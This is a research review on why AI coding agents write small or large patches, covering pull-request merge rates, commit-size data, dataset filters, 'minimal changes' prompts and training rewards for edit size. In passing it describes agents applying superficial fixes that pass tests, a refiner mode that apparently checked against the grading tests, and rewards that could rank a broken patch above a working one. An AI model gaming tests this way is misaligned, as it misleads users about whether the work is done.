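In real projects, maintainers merge agents' pull requests less often than people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* reports merge rates of 76.8% for agents and 82.8% for people. The gap is wider for performance work, where *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 54.4% for agents and 73.3% for people. The agents' performance pull requests were also larger, with a median of 130.5 changed lines compared with 81 for people.

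The measured effect of size on the merge rate is modest. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five agents and found that the unmerged ones tended to be larger, with a Cliff's delta of 0.17 for changed lines. This statistic is the probability that a random unmerged pull request is larger than a random merged one, minus the probability that it is smaller. Ignoring ties, the unmerged one is larger 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% if size made no difference.

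The same paper states that each extra line lowers the odds of a merge by about 1%, but its regression coefficient, −0.0000028 per line, implies a fall of about 0.3% per thousand lines. The smaller figure may understate the effect, because a few enormous pull requests can flatten a straight-line estimate. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) used the logarithm of size instead and found that larger changes were less likely to be merged, even after controlling for the agent and for reviewers' involvement.

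Other measures of size give mixed results. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, each additional commit lowered the odds of a merge by about 5%, but the numbers of files and directories made no significant difference. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that pull requests with more commits were more likely to be merged if they came from Copilot or Codex, but less likely if they came from Devin. The number of commits is also a poor measure of the original patch's size, because commits can accumulate during a difficult review.

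Maintainers don't seem to hold refactoring against an agent when it is the purpose of the pull request. These are the merge rates from Ehsani and colleagues:

| Agent | Bug fixes | Refactoring | Number of refactoring pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82% | 80% | 1,413 |
| Cursor | 68% | 65% | 111 |
| Claude Code | 57% | 50% | 26 |
| Devin | 43% | 57% | 437 |
| Copilot | 42% | 48% | 301 |

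Across all the agents combined, about 70% of refactoring pull requests were accepted, compared with 64% of bug fixes and 84% of documentation changes, the highest rate. The refactoring figure covers pull requests labelled as refactoring, so it doesn't show how maintainers respond to refactoring inside a bug fix.

None of these comparisons isolates a preference for small patches, because easy tasks tend to need smaller patches and are also easier to get right. Suppose maintainers merge 90% of patches for easy tasks and 50% for hard ones, regardless of size. If 70% of small patches but only 30% of large patches are for easy tasks, the merge rates are:

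small patches: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%

large patches: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 62%

The small patches lead by 16 points even though the maintainers ignored size completely.

*Merged, Not Measured* reduces this problem by comparing performance fixes by the same agent and within the same project. Merged fixes were smaller overall, with a median of 90 lines compared with 159 for rejected ones, but this difference did not persist in the narrower comparisons. The difference in the share of changed lines that were deletions did persist, at 0.26 for merged fixes and 0.15 for rejected ones. This fits poorly with the idea that reviewers favour guards, since a guard only adds lines while a shared function replaces existing ones. Acceptance rose with the agent's track record in the project, from about a third to 70%, and that record mattered more than the coded content of the fix.

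Reviewers' stated reasons for rejection rarely concern structure. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 353 rejected agent pull requests. They attributed 35.7% to clear failures by the agent and 31.2% to workflow matters such as duplicates or inactivity, and found no visible reason for the rest. They report no effect of size or task type.

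Ehsani and colleagues classified 562 rejected pull requests, of which 228 had received no meaningful human review, 142 duplicated other work and 99 failed automated checks. One maintainer objected to size: "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs." The classification has a category for incomplete solutions but none for missing structural work. Nachuma and Zibran read 30 unmerged pull requests and attributed 10 to design disagreements, but these could include designs that reviewers considered too ambitious as well as too narrow.

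A merge doesn't always reflect a reviewer's judgment, either. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that the people running the agents merged 306 of their own agents' fixes, 209 of them within an hour. Almost all of those 209 had no written comments. A model trained to produce mergeable patches would partly learn what its operators accept without discussion.

### From a merge to a model

The best-documented way that code review affects training is through the choice of tasks. SWE-bench and many training sets like it are built from merged pull requests, so their reference patches include whatever reviewers asked for. This could counteract minimal-diff bias, because review often leads developers to add refactoring. Models also learn by imitating merged changes, which model developers sometimes filter by size first.

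The custom of sending refactoring separately could have the opposite effect. If the library's developers follow it, a filter that requires a fail-to-pass test keeps their bug fix and discards the refactoring. The custom and the filters are documented, but their combined effect on a model's habits is an inference.

Learned models that score patches could carry reviewers' preferences more directly, but *SWE-RM* takes its labels from tests instead. Its developers collected agents' attempts at coding tasks and labelled each one by whether it passed the fail-to-pass tests. They trained a model to answer "yes" or "no" for each attempt, and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

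score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

The reward in reinforcement learning is this score plus a base of 1 for a resolved issue, −0.5 for an unfinished attempt and 0 otherwise. An agent trained this way resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone.

Even without reviewers' labels, such a score can favour one passing patch over another. If the guard scored 0.9 and the shared function 0.6, their rewards would be 1.9 and 1.6, although both passed the tests. The guard might score higher if small patches had passed more often in the scorer's training data, but this is conjecture.

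Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, describe a route that does start with people's decisions. They trained a critic, a model that scores an agent's work, on records of real use of the OpenHands agent. The records contain 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent finishes. About 6% of the segments had a known merge outcome, and 4% had enough information to calculate code survival:

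survival = agent's lines still in the final merged change / all lines the agent added or modified

A language model also labelled each segment for up to 24 features, including complaints about scope and requests to undo work, so the critic could learn from segments with no known outcome. Critics trained only on benchmark attempts did no better than chance at predicting merges or survival in real use, which supports METR's finding that test results and human judgments of patches differ.

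Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a coding model on 3,673 segments whose code had survived in full. Its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.6% to 50.4%, while training on the same number of random segments gave 46.2%. Training on code that people chose to keep can therefore improve a model, at least on a small scale.

Requiring every line to survive could also favour short patches, for the same reason an exact-match reward does. If each line independently has a 1% chance of changing before the merge, the 4-line guard survives intact 96% of the time and the 40-line shared function 67% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because reviewers' edits tend to cluster. One version of the critic would avoid most of this bias, because it counted a patch as successful when at least half of its lines survived.

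In the OpenHands data, segments in which the agent added unrequested functionality had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than other segments. The type of task might explain this small difference, but the data don't suggest that people consistently punish over-editing. If the feedback strongly favoured minimal patches, one would expect these segments to have a lower success rate.

Luo and colleagues built a preference for concise patches into the data they used to train a refiner, a small model that shortens patches produced by other systems. Some of the 5,540 examples pair a tangled commit with the bug fix it contained, so the refiner learns to drop refactoring and other mixed-in changes. In other examples, a language model had inflated a developer's patch, for instance by refactoring several places when a local change would do, and the refiner learned to recover the original.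 This refiner might turn the shared function back into the guard. But it also learns to remove case-by-case checks and fixes that leave the root cause in place, so the training doesn't simply favour the most superficial repair.

Direct feedback from users is the most speculative route for the leading commercial agents. A company could record which edits its users keep or undo and reward the model accordingly, much as the OpenHands researchers did. Whether the largest developers do this, and how it would affect patch size, is conjecture. Timing would probably matter, because a user who sees the crash disappear has good reason to accept the guard immediately, while the harm from the two unfixed copies may not become apparent for months.

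## What do models learn from human commits?

A model's training starts with text that people wrote, including code and commits, so the model can pick up developers' habits even if nobody scores its patches. Most human commits are small, and the usual argument is that a model that imitates them will write small fixes too. But developers also refactor while fixing issues, and agents seem to do so less often than the developers they supposedly imitate.

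### Small commits and large ones

*A Model of the Commit Size Distribution of Open Source* (Kolassa, Riehle and Salim, 2014) measured 8.7 million commits from 11,143 projects. The median commit changed 16 lines, but the mean was 466 because a few commits were very large. The most common size was one line. According to Riehle, commits of that size made up more than 12% of the total, and commits of up to 100 lines made up more than 83%.

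By this standard, the library's 40-line patch with the shared function is ordinary. About a third of commits in medium-sized projects are larger, according to the curve Kolassa and colleagues fitted.

The picture changes if one counts lines instead of commits. Half of the commits had at most 16 lines each, and the next 40% had at most 261. Together, these nine-tenths of commits contribute at most this much to the mean of 466:

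0.5 × 16 + 0.4 × 261 ≈ 112 lines

The largest tenth of commits therefore contain at least 76% of all changed lines. A model trained to predict every line of every commit would train mostly on large commits, so there is no obvious reason to expect small patches from training on the raw data.

Many large commits have little to do with restructuring, though. In *What do large commits tell us?*, Hindle, German and Holt (2008) examined 2,000 commits, the 1% that touched the most files in each of nine projects. The most frequent types included new modules, documentation, new features and merges. Large commits were still more likely to improve existing code than to fix faults, whereas in an earlier study of small changes, 33% fixed faults and 8% improved code. Removing the largest commits would therefore remove some restructuring along with a lot of generated documentation and imported code.

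Restructuring also happens in small commits. Hattori and Lanza, in *On the Nature of Commits*, sorted 72,351 commits by the number of files they touched and by keywords in their messages. In most of the nine projects, about half of the commits touched a single file. Bug fixes produced more commits of one to five files than any other activity. But in the chat program aMSN, about 90% of the commits labelled as re-engineering also touched one to five files, compared with 95% of bug fixes. The re-engineering label covers much more than refactoring, because words like "remove" and "change" trigger it.

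### How much refactoring does a bug fix contain?

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, recruited volunteers to label every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from Apache's Java projects. Four people labelled each line independently, and a label counted if at least three agreed.

| Purpose of the changed line | All files | Production code only |
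|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Tests | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No agreement | 15.0% | 17.4% |

Tian and colleagues cite this study for the claim that only about half of the code in bug-fixing commits serves the fix, and add that the rest is often refactoring or unrelated work. The first claim is right for production code, but the second is misleading, because most of the rest is documentation, whitespace and lines that the volunteers couldn't agree on. The one-half figure is also an average over lines, which a few large commits pull down. In the median commit, 75% of the production lines served the fix.

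Only 7.8% of the commits contained production lines that the volunteers agreed were refactoring. The true share is probably higher, because nearly 30% of commits had disputed production lines, and most disagreements were about whether a line was part of the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement.

Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black (2009), in *How We Refactor, and How We Know It*, arrived at a much higher figure for the programming environment Eclipse. They took 20 commits whose messages contained words such as "move" or "rename" and 20 whose messages did not, then compared the code before and after each one. Five of the first group and six of the second mixed refactoring with other work. Another six, all in the first group, were pure refactoring. Only about 10% of Eclipse commits had such messages, so the estimates for all commits are:

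mixed: 0.1 × 5/20 + 0.9 × 6/20 ≈ 30%

pure: 0.1 × 6/20 + 0.9 × 0/20 = 3%

These are rough numbers from 40 commits, and the programmers were not typical, since they mainly maintained Eclipse's own refactoring tools. Still, by the same weighting, about 98% of individual refactorings were in mixed commits. Searching commit messages for refactoring will miss most of it, and a filter that removes pure refactoring commits will leave most refactorings in the data.

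### What the filters remove

Developers of training sets seldom use the raw commit history. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) built one of the strictest selections, CommitPackFT, to teach models to follow instructions about code. They started with GitHub commits up to 2016 and discarded every commit that touched more than one file, partly to avoid the complexity of multi-file changes. They then cut the remaining 4 terabytes to about 2 gigabytes, or 742,273 commits. They kept a commit only if the code before and after the change totaled between 50 and 768 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) and the commit message began with a verb from a list.

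CommitPackFT excludes structural work mainly through its limits on files and length. Its list allows "refactor", "restructure" and "reorganize", but no example can move code from one file to another. If a line takes about ten tokens, a file that hardly changes can be only about 38 lines long, which leaves little to reorganise.

Training sets for coding agents tend to filter human commits by purpose. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes a set drawn from Python projects with more than 500 stars and 100 contributors. It uses the same script as SWE-bench, and that script requires a linked issue and changed tests. *SWE-rebench* applies similar rules, which cut about 450,000 pull requests to 153,400 candidates. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) also applies similar rules and requires the project to have at least 10,000 lines of code.

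Choosing large projects may itself slightly favour small changes. Kolassa and colleagues found that commits under 13 lines were about 6 percentage points more common in projects with at least 48 developers than in those with five or fewer. They suggest that larger teams may keep commits small to avoid merge conflicts, or that formal review may favour small patches.

SWE-RL, the method that rewards similarity to the reference patch, draws on a much broader collection. To build it, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) gathered 24 million merged pull requests from 2015 to 2024 and reduced them to about 11 million by removing those that were empty, came from bots, changed only things like version numbers, or had an extremely large number of changes. Their example of an extremely large pull request is one where a developer uploaded a directory of data files by mistake, so the size rule may have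 removed little real restructuring. For reinforcement learning, they used only pull requests that changed program files and had a linked issue asking for a bug fix.

The library shows how differently these rules treat structural change. Its developers could introduce the shared function in the same pull request as the fix and a test, or send it separately as a pure refactoring:

| Training data | Shared function with the fix | Shared function sent separately |
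|---|---|---|
| CommitPackFT | Excluded: several files | Excluded: several files |
| SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench, SWE-Bench++ | Kept | Excluded: resolves no issue |
| SWE-RL, full collection | Kept | Kept |
| SWE-RL, examples for reinforcement learning | Kept | Excluded: no bug report |

Some newer datasets are more permissive. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) uses pull requests for midtraining, a stage between a model's general training and its fine-tuning. It keeps merged pull requests written by people and drops any example longer than 32,000 tokens, which removes less than 10% of the Python ones. If each example includes the files it edits, this limit will disproportionately remove changes spread over many files. *daVinci-Env* (2026) includes Python projects with as few as five stars, so it may contain more work by small teams.

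*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-Gym, repairs some issue statements and flags 53 tasks whose issue contains the full solution or whose fail-to-pass tests appear unrelated to the issue. The strict version of the dataset has 1,034 tasks. The cleanup should make the reward more accurate, but it can't add the pure refactorings that SWE-Gym never collected.

### How the format shapes a patch

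How developers present commits to a model can matter as much as which commits they choose. Wei and colleagues at first gave the model only the files each pull request had modified. The model then "consistently generated edits for every code file presented" and couldn't handle irrelevant files. They note that Jimenez and colleagues had seen the same problem when fine-tuning a model for SWE-bench.

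This happened because the developers had edited every file shown in those examples, so a model that always edited every file fitted the data perfectly. To correct this, Wei and colleagues used another model to list relevant but unchanged files for each pull request, and added those files to the examples.

This is direct evidence that the format of training data can determine the scope of a patch, although the paper gives no measurements of the effect. It also goes against the usual account of human commits, because such a model would edit all three of the library's readers if it saw them, even for a bug that affected only one. Agents may be less prone to this error, because they choose which files to open and typically read many that they don't change.

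Every example in CommitPackFT edits exactly one file, so a model trained on it alone would never see a fix that spans several files. Muennighoff and colleagues tested fixes within single functions, planting a bug by hand in each of 164 short functions in six languages. The StarCoder model fixed 8.7% of the Python bugs before fine-tuning and 30.4% after training on 5,000 CommitPackFT commits and some general dialogues. Training on dialogues alone helped much less. The researchers write that the commits "likely taught" the model to make small, targeted changes.

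That is plausible, but other models often failed the test by returning the faulty function unchanged, so the model may have learned in part just to change something. The test also can't show whether the model had learned to avoid restructuring, because every task was a single function with one small bug.

Wei and colleagues also tried imitating developers more literally, by training an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the contents of pull requests. Each example began with the code and the issue, if there was one, and the model had to predict the developers' commits in order, with review comments in between. It wasn't trained to predict the surrounding code, so it learned from the changes themselves. After this and some fine-tuning, it resolved 31.0% of SWE-bench Verified.

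Examples like these could teach a model to restructure code when a reviewer asks for it. But Wei and colleagues truncated overlong examples at the end, where the last commits are. Coelho and Massoni found that many pull requests gain refactorings after their initial commits, so the truncation may remove a disproportionate share of the refactorings.

### Does imitation explain the missing refactoring?

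Training a model to predict text pushes it towards the frequencies in its data, so a perfect imitator would refactor as often as developers do. On Multi-SWE-bench, agents refactored in 21% of patches and developers in 37%, which counts against simple imitation. Tian and colleagues suggest that agents inherit tangled refactoring from human code. This may explain why agents do it at all, but not why they do it less often than developers.

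The test is weaker than it looks, because estimates of the human rate vary enormously:

| Changes | Share that mix refactoring with other work |
|---|---|
| Apache bug-fixing commits, labelled by hand | 7.8% |
| Commits in defect-prediction datasets, as cited by Tian and colleagues | 15.8% |
| Eclipse commits, inspected by hand | about 30% |
| Developers' patches on Multi-SWE-bench, detected by RefactoringMiner | 36.7% |

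Part of the variation comes from the method. Herbold and colleagues used an early version of RefactoringMiner to suggest labels, and it marked 23,682 lines as refactoring. The volunteers agreed on that label for only 5,297 lines in total, and they judged over a fifth of the marked lines to be part of the bug fix. The tool has improved since then, but its rates still aren't comparable with those from human readers. This problem doesn't apply to the gap on Multi-SWE-bench, because the same tool examined both groups.

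The unit of comparison may matter more. A reference patch combines all the commits in a pull request, whereas a model may have learned much of what it knows from single commits. Suppose each commit has a 15.8% chance of containing refactoring, independently of the others. The chance for a pull request with n commits is then:

1 − 0.842ⁿ

This gives 29% for two commits and 40% for three. A model that accurately learned to write one commit's worth of changes would refactor less often than developers do in a whole pull request. Ottenhof and colleagues compared commits with commits and found that Codex refactored almost exactly as often as developers did. This result fits the explanation, although the projects differed.

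Even a model with the right frequencies may not reproduce them in its output. Developers often run models at a low temperature, a setting that makes likely choices even likelier. If a model gives refactoring a probability p and there are only two options, a temperature of T changes that probability to:

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

With p at 37%, the model would refactor 26% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 7% of the time at 0.2. If it always took the likeliest option, it would never refactor. At a low enough temperature, the model would write the guard nearly every time, even if the guard were only slightly more common than the shared function in human commits. Real models apply the temperature to each token instead of to the whole decision, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

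Another defense of the imitation hypothesis, that filtering removed the refactoring before training, works for CommitPackFT but poorly for datasets that require an issue and tests. Those rules mostly exclude pure refactorings, which were only 3% of commits in the Eclipse sample. Over a third of the reference patches in Multi-SWE-bench, which extends a benchmark built with the same rules, still contain refactoring. Pure refactorings may have become more common since 2009, if more projects now ask contributors to submit them separately, but the filters still leave many commits to imitate that mix refactoring with other changes.

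Commits record the result of a restructuring but not the thinking behind it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared commits with logs from Eclipse's refactoring tools and found 31 refactorings that did not appear in the commits. Most seemed to affect code that the programmer later removed or hadn't yet committed. The reasons for a restructuring, such as a plan to support a fourth file format, can also be missing. A model that saw only the issue and the patch would learn that developers sometimes restructure for no apparent reason, and sampling at a low temperature would then suppress restructuring in its output.

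*daVinci-Env* collects the full sequence of commits, which recovers some of the intermediate steps but not the plans. Missing context is therefore a plausible explanation for the gap, and more human commits of the same kind wouldn't supply that context.

The remaining reply is that later training overrides what the model learned from commits. A fairly small amount of training can change how a model edits code. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 2 billion tokens, the share of its edits in the correct format rose from 12% to 96%. The bug-fixing gains in *OctoPack* came from only 5,000 commits and a few thousand dialogues. Neither experiment measured refactoring, so they show only that later training could have overridden a habit of restructuring.

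## Does changing the instructions or the training signal change the patch?

Comparisons between agents and developers don't show why agents write small patches, because the two differ in training, instructions and knowledge of the project. An experiment that changes only one of these gives better evidence. Instructions should be checked first, because many of the agents in those comparisons were probably told to keep their patches small.

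### Prompts that ask for minimal changes

In its published prompt for running Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) on SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic asked the agent to "make the minimal changes" to non-test files that would satisfy the issue. Many later research prompts contain nearly the same sentence. *SWE-Edit* (2026) gives it to both a new agent and the baseline. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) uses it to evaluate agents in OpenHands, and *OS-Bench* (2026) asks OpenHands twice for minimal changes. A GPT-4.1 session printed in *SWE-rebench* includes the sentence with the typo "non-tests files". The prompt in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), which draws on SWE-agent, has the same typo, so people seem to be copying the text.

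Other prompts don't use the word "minimal". *CASPER* (2026) reproduces the SWE-bench prompt from mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness. That prompt asks for changes to non-test files. The prompt in *Dyad* (2026) asks the agent to fix the issue and keep reproduction scripts out of the patch, while the one in *Socratic-SWE* asks for a diff with "only the intended changes". By contrast, the prompt in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks for a general solution that isn't hardcoded to the reported cases. An agent following that instruction might look at the library's other two readers.

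A prompt can also discourage restructuring without mentioning patch size. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark, explains that its prompt forbids changes to the tests because a model might otherwise make a sensible refactor, such as renaming a method, and then fail the hidden tests. The ban therefore gives the agent a reason to keep existing names.

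There is less evidence about products. The prompt in *Slipstream* (2026) follows the one in OpenHands, which has users outside research, and includes the line "Focus on making the minimal changes needed to solve the problem". Claude Code, Codex and Copilot use their own prompts, so benchmark results obtained with the "minimal changes" line may not describe the patches their users get.

The sentence asking for minimal changes affects the two main findings about agents' patches in opposite ways. If agents change more lines than developers despite it, their own tendency to write large patches is probably stronger than the figures show. But if they refactor less than developers with it in the prompt, the sentence may explain part of the gap. The patches that Tian and colleagues analysed came partly from SWE-agent and OpenHands, where this wording is common. The low rate of refactoring in the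 patches is therefore weak evidence about the models' own preferences until someone repeats the runs without the sentence.

Anthropic reported that some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patches failed the hidden tests because the model had applied "a bandaid instead of a deeper refactor". The prompt had asked for minimal changes, so the model may have been following instructions rather than showing its own preference for adding a guard. The failures also show that hidden tests sometimes require the deeper change.

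Training environments use the sentence too. *CodeLift* (2026), a method for training agents by reinforcement learning, includes it in the template for every method it compares. A reward that depends only on tests doesn't enforce such an instruction. Training could even teach a model to ignore the word "minimal", though this is conjecture.

### Does asking for a smaller patch work?

For single functions, it does. Zhu and colleagues gave models a faulty function and asked them to fix and complete it. In a second condition they added "but keep as much of the original code as possible", and changed nothing else. To measure the effect, let C be the faulty function, G the known repair and M the model's repair. The distance d is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one function into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Then:

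excess(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

An excess of 0 means the model changed as much as the known repair did. Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the extra clause lowered the average excess among passing repairs from 0.195 to 0.131, and the excess fell in all 50. The pass rate rose slightly, from 81.5% to 83.7%. The models that over-edited most also improved most. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort went from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 went from 0.070 to 0.056.

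Stronger wording had a stronger effect on Qwen3-14B, a small open model:

| Added instruction | Excess | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

Older models responded less reliably. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares repair prompts with and without a request for minimal changes. With the request, GPT-4 produced a correct Python repair no larger than the reference fix 63% of the time, up from 52%. In Verilog, a hardware description language, that share rose from 2% to 22%, but the overall pass rate fell from 70% to 56%. A 3-billion-parameter model hardly responded to the request in either language.

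The result for whole repositories looks like a contradiction. Luo and colleagues grouped the 28 systems in their survey by whether the prompts asked for minimal patches explicitly, implicitly or not at all. Patches from systems with explicit requests exceeded the developers' line counts by 209% on average, compared with 191% for systems with no request and 50% for those with implicit requests. (These averages must leave out some extreme patches, because a plain average over the 28 systems would be above 1,000%.) Luo and colleagues conclude that prompting for minimality can hardly reduce patch size, and Goel and colleagues repeat this conclusion.

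The survey can't support that conclusion, because nobody changed a prompt. The systems also differ in their models, their tools and whether they revise their patches repeatedly. Developers whose agent wrote bloated patches had more reason to add the instruction, and that alone could hide a real effect. Luo and colleagues describe the finding as an association.

In a test closer to an experiment, they prompted Claude 4.5 Sonnet to make finished patches from four systems more concise. On average, the patches went from 242% larger than the developers' to 18% larger, but the number of resolved tasks fell by between 29 and 44 per system, out of 500. So prompting can shrink repository patches, at least as a separate step, though the model also cut code that some fixes needed.

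Goel and colleagues found a similar limit when they asked agents to audit their own patches. The agents identified only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they flagged was needed. Using the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests to decide what to remove caught 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the code removed was needed. Even so, 89% of the patches trimmed this way resolved the task.

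### Why functions and repositories may differ

Different methods probably explain part of the disagreement, since Zhu and colleagues compared each model with itself, while Luo and colleagues compared different systems. The surplus also differed between the studies. A model that returns one function cannot add a test file, so everything extra is in the function's code. Among the most bloated passing repairs that Zhu and colleagues examined, 64% added broad defensive checks and 63% reworked how the function computed its result. A request to keep the original code addresses both directly.

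Most of the extra lines in agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified are tests and documentation. The usual instruction to keep changes minimal covers only non-test files, so an agent can follow it and still submit a long patch. Most of the newer models that Goel and colleagues studied also already change fewer lines of code in total than developers do, which leaves less code to trim.

The longer prompts also contain competing requests. Those in *SWE-Edit* and *SWE-rebench* include a request for minimal changes, followed by an instruction to think about edge cases and handle them. For the library, the first favours a 4-line guard, and the second might add checks for spaces, comments and missing files. These explanations fit the evidence, but none of the studies tests them. A simple experiment would be to run one agent on the same issues with and without the request for minimal changes, and measure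 tests, code and refactoring separately.

Refactoring needs to be measured separately because the function-level tasks were built so that restructuring is never the right answer. On those tasks, a preservation clause can only help. In the library, keeping as much of the original code as possible means keeping all three copies of the line-splitting routine. If the owners want the shared function, the clause would make the agent's choice worse.

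### Training on edit size

Zhu and colleagues next tried to train the preference into a model, so that it would need no reminder. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4,141 programs into which they had planted between one and ten errors. They compared four methods:

1. **Fine-tuning on minimal repairs.** The model imitates repairs that simply reverse the planted errors.
2. **Fine-tuning on its own repairs.** The model attempts each task eight times, and then imitates up to three of the smallest repairs that pass.
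3. **Preference training.** The model learns to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model makes 16 attempts at each task.

The reward in the last method is:

r(M) = 0.1 − excess(M) if the repair passes, and −0.2 if it fails

They then tested the models on 20 types of error that had not appeared in training, and on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%:

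| Method | Pass rate | Excess | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on minimal repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on its own repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The first method produced the smallest repairs, but the model had mostly memorised how to undo particular errors. It repaired 93.2% of programs with familiar types of error and fewer than half of those with new ones, so edit size can be misleading by itself. Reinforcement learning kept edits small without that drop on new types of error. Edits were also smaller on real Java bugs, where the 4-billion-parameter model changed 35 tokens per repair after training, down from 52. Its pass rate on those bugs was about 7% before and after training, so this result is evidence about edit size more than about useful repairs.

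The reward penalizes large correct edits so heavily that a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a failed one. This does no harm when the right repair is known to be tiny, but applying the same reward to repositories would teach an agent that a working restructuring can be worse than a broken patch.

Luo and colleagues trained for concision at the repository level, but they left the agent alone. Their tool, RECAP, has the refiner shorten the agent's finished patch, given the issue and the relevant code. They fine-tuned this model, Qwen-3.5-27B, on their pairs of long and short patches with written reasoning, and followed this with DPO. In the DPO pairs, the preferred patch was the developers' own and the rejected one was a longer patch from the fine-tuned model. These are averages over the four systems:

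| Who revised the patches | Tasks resolved, of 500 | Lines changed, relative to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 325 | +242% |
| Refiner before training | 293 | +37% |
| Refiner after fine-tuning | 276 | +15% |
| Refiner after fine-tuning and DPO | 332 | +4% |

Fine-tuning alone taught the refiner to cut too much, and DPO corrected this. Luo and colleagues attribute the correction to DPO contrasting good patches with the model's over-aggressive cuts. But the rejected patches in their data were too long, which doesn't fit that explanation. A simpler explanation is that the preferred patches always worked, while the rejected ones may not have.

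The gain of seven tasks is a net figure. Across the four systems, the refiner broke 93 patches that had resolved their issue and fixed 121 that had not. An alternative mode, which restores the original patch whenever the shorter one fails the tests, resolved 354 tasks on average. But this mode seems to have used the same tests that graded the result, which a developer with an open issue does not have.

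Shorter patches were sometimes better organised. In one example, an agent had handled four connection settings with four nearly identical blocks of code, and the refiner replaced them with a loop. This is like the shared function on a small scale, except that the refiner removed duplication the agent had just written rather than duplication already in the project. The code also grew about 40% less with the refined patches than with the developers' patches. Some of that difference may be work that the maintainers wanted but the tests didn't check.

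Luo and colleagues report that the method from *QiMeng-PRepair* resolved 49 to 102 fewer tasks than the original systems on the same benchmark. This result is weak evidence about rewards for small edits, because the method wrote each patch from scratch with a small model, while RECAP started from a stronger agent's work.

### What happens when only the tests count?

Training can evidently change edit size when size is part of the training signal. Whether ordinary test-based training changed it is a separate question, and answering it requires the same model before and after such training. Ke and colleagues made this comparison for single functions. They trained models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family on about 10,000 faulty programs in Python and 11,000 in Verilog. In one run, the reward depended only on correctness. In a second run with the same data and settings, it also depended on size:

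R = 1 − T × β × P if the repair is correct, and 0 otherwise

P = σ[(D − mean of D) / standard deviation of D]

D is the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of lines in the faulty program. The mean and standard deviation cover the correct attempts at the same task, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A correct repair that is large compared with the other correct ones therefore has a P close to 1. T is 1 if the share of correct attempts reaches a threshold α, and 0 otherwise, so size doesn't affect the reward on tasks the model still mostly fails. Unlike SWE-RL's reward, this one doesn't need a reference patch.

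In the best setting, α was 0.8 and β was only 0.05, so a correct repair never scored below 0.95. The penalty still has a strong effect when every attempt passes, because the original GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a model makes four correct attempts, with D at 0.1 for three of them and 0.7 for the last. The rewards are about 0.98 and 0.96, which GRPO turns into +0.58 for each small repair and −1.73 for the large one. Three successes and one failure would produce the same numbers, so training pushes the model away from the large repair as strongly as it would from a broken one.

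In the next table, the first figure in each cell is the pass rate. The figure in brackets, calculated from the published results, is the share of passing repairs that were no larger than the reference fix.

| Model and language | Before training | Tests only | Tests and edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, Python | 86% (70%) | 90% (53%) | 91% (90%) |
| 7 billion parameters, Verilog | 57% (64%) | 68% (12%) | 69% (99%) |
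| 3 billion parameters, Python | 54% (63%) | 81% (43%) | 79% (86%) |
| 3 billion parameters, Verilog | 46% (74%) | 48% (39%) | 53% (71%) |

Training on tests alone made passing repairs larger in all four cases, the opposite of what the usual account of minimal-diff bias predicts. For the smaller model in Python, repairs may have grown because the model solved many more of the harder tasks after training. That can't explain the larger model's results in Verilog, where correct small repairs fell from 37% of all attempts to 8%.

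In one of the Python tasks, a function rounded numbers ending in .5 the wrong way, and swapping two calls would have fixed it. The model trained on tests alone rewrote the whole function and introduced new errors, while the model trained on both signals changed only the two lines with those calls.

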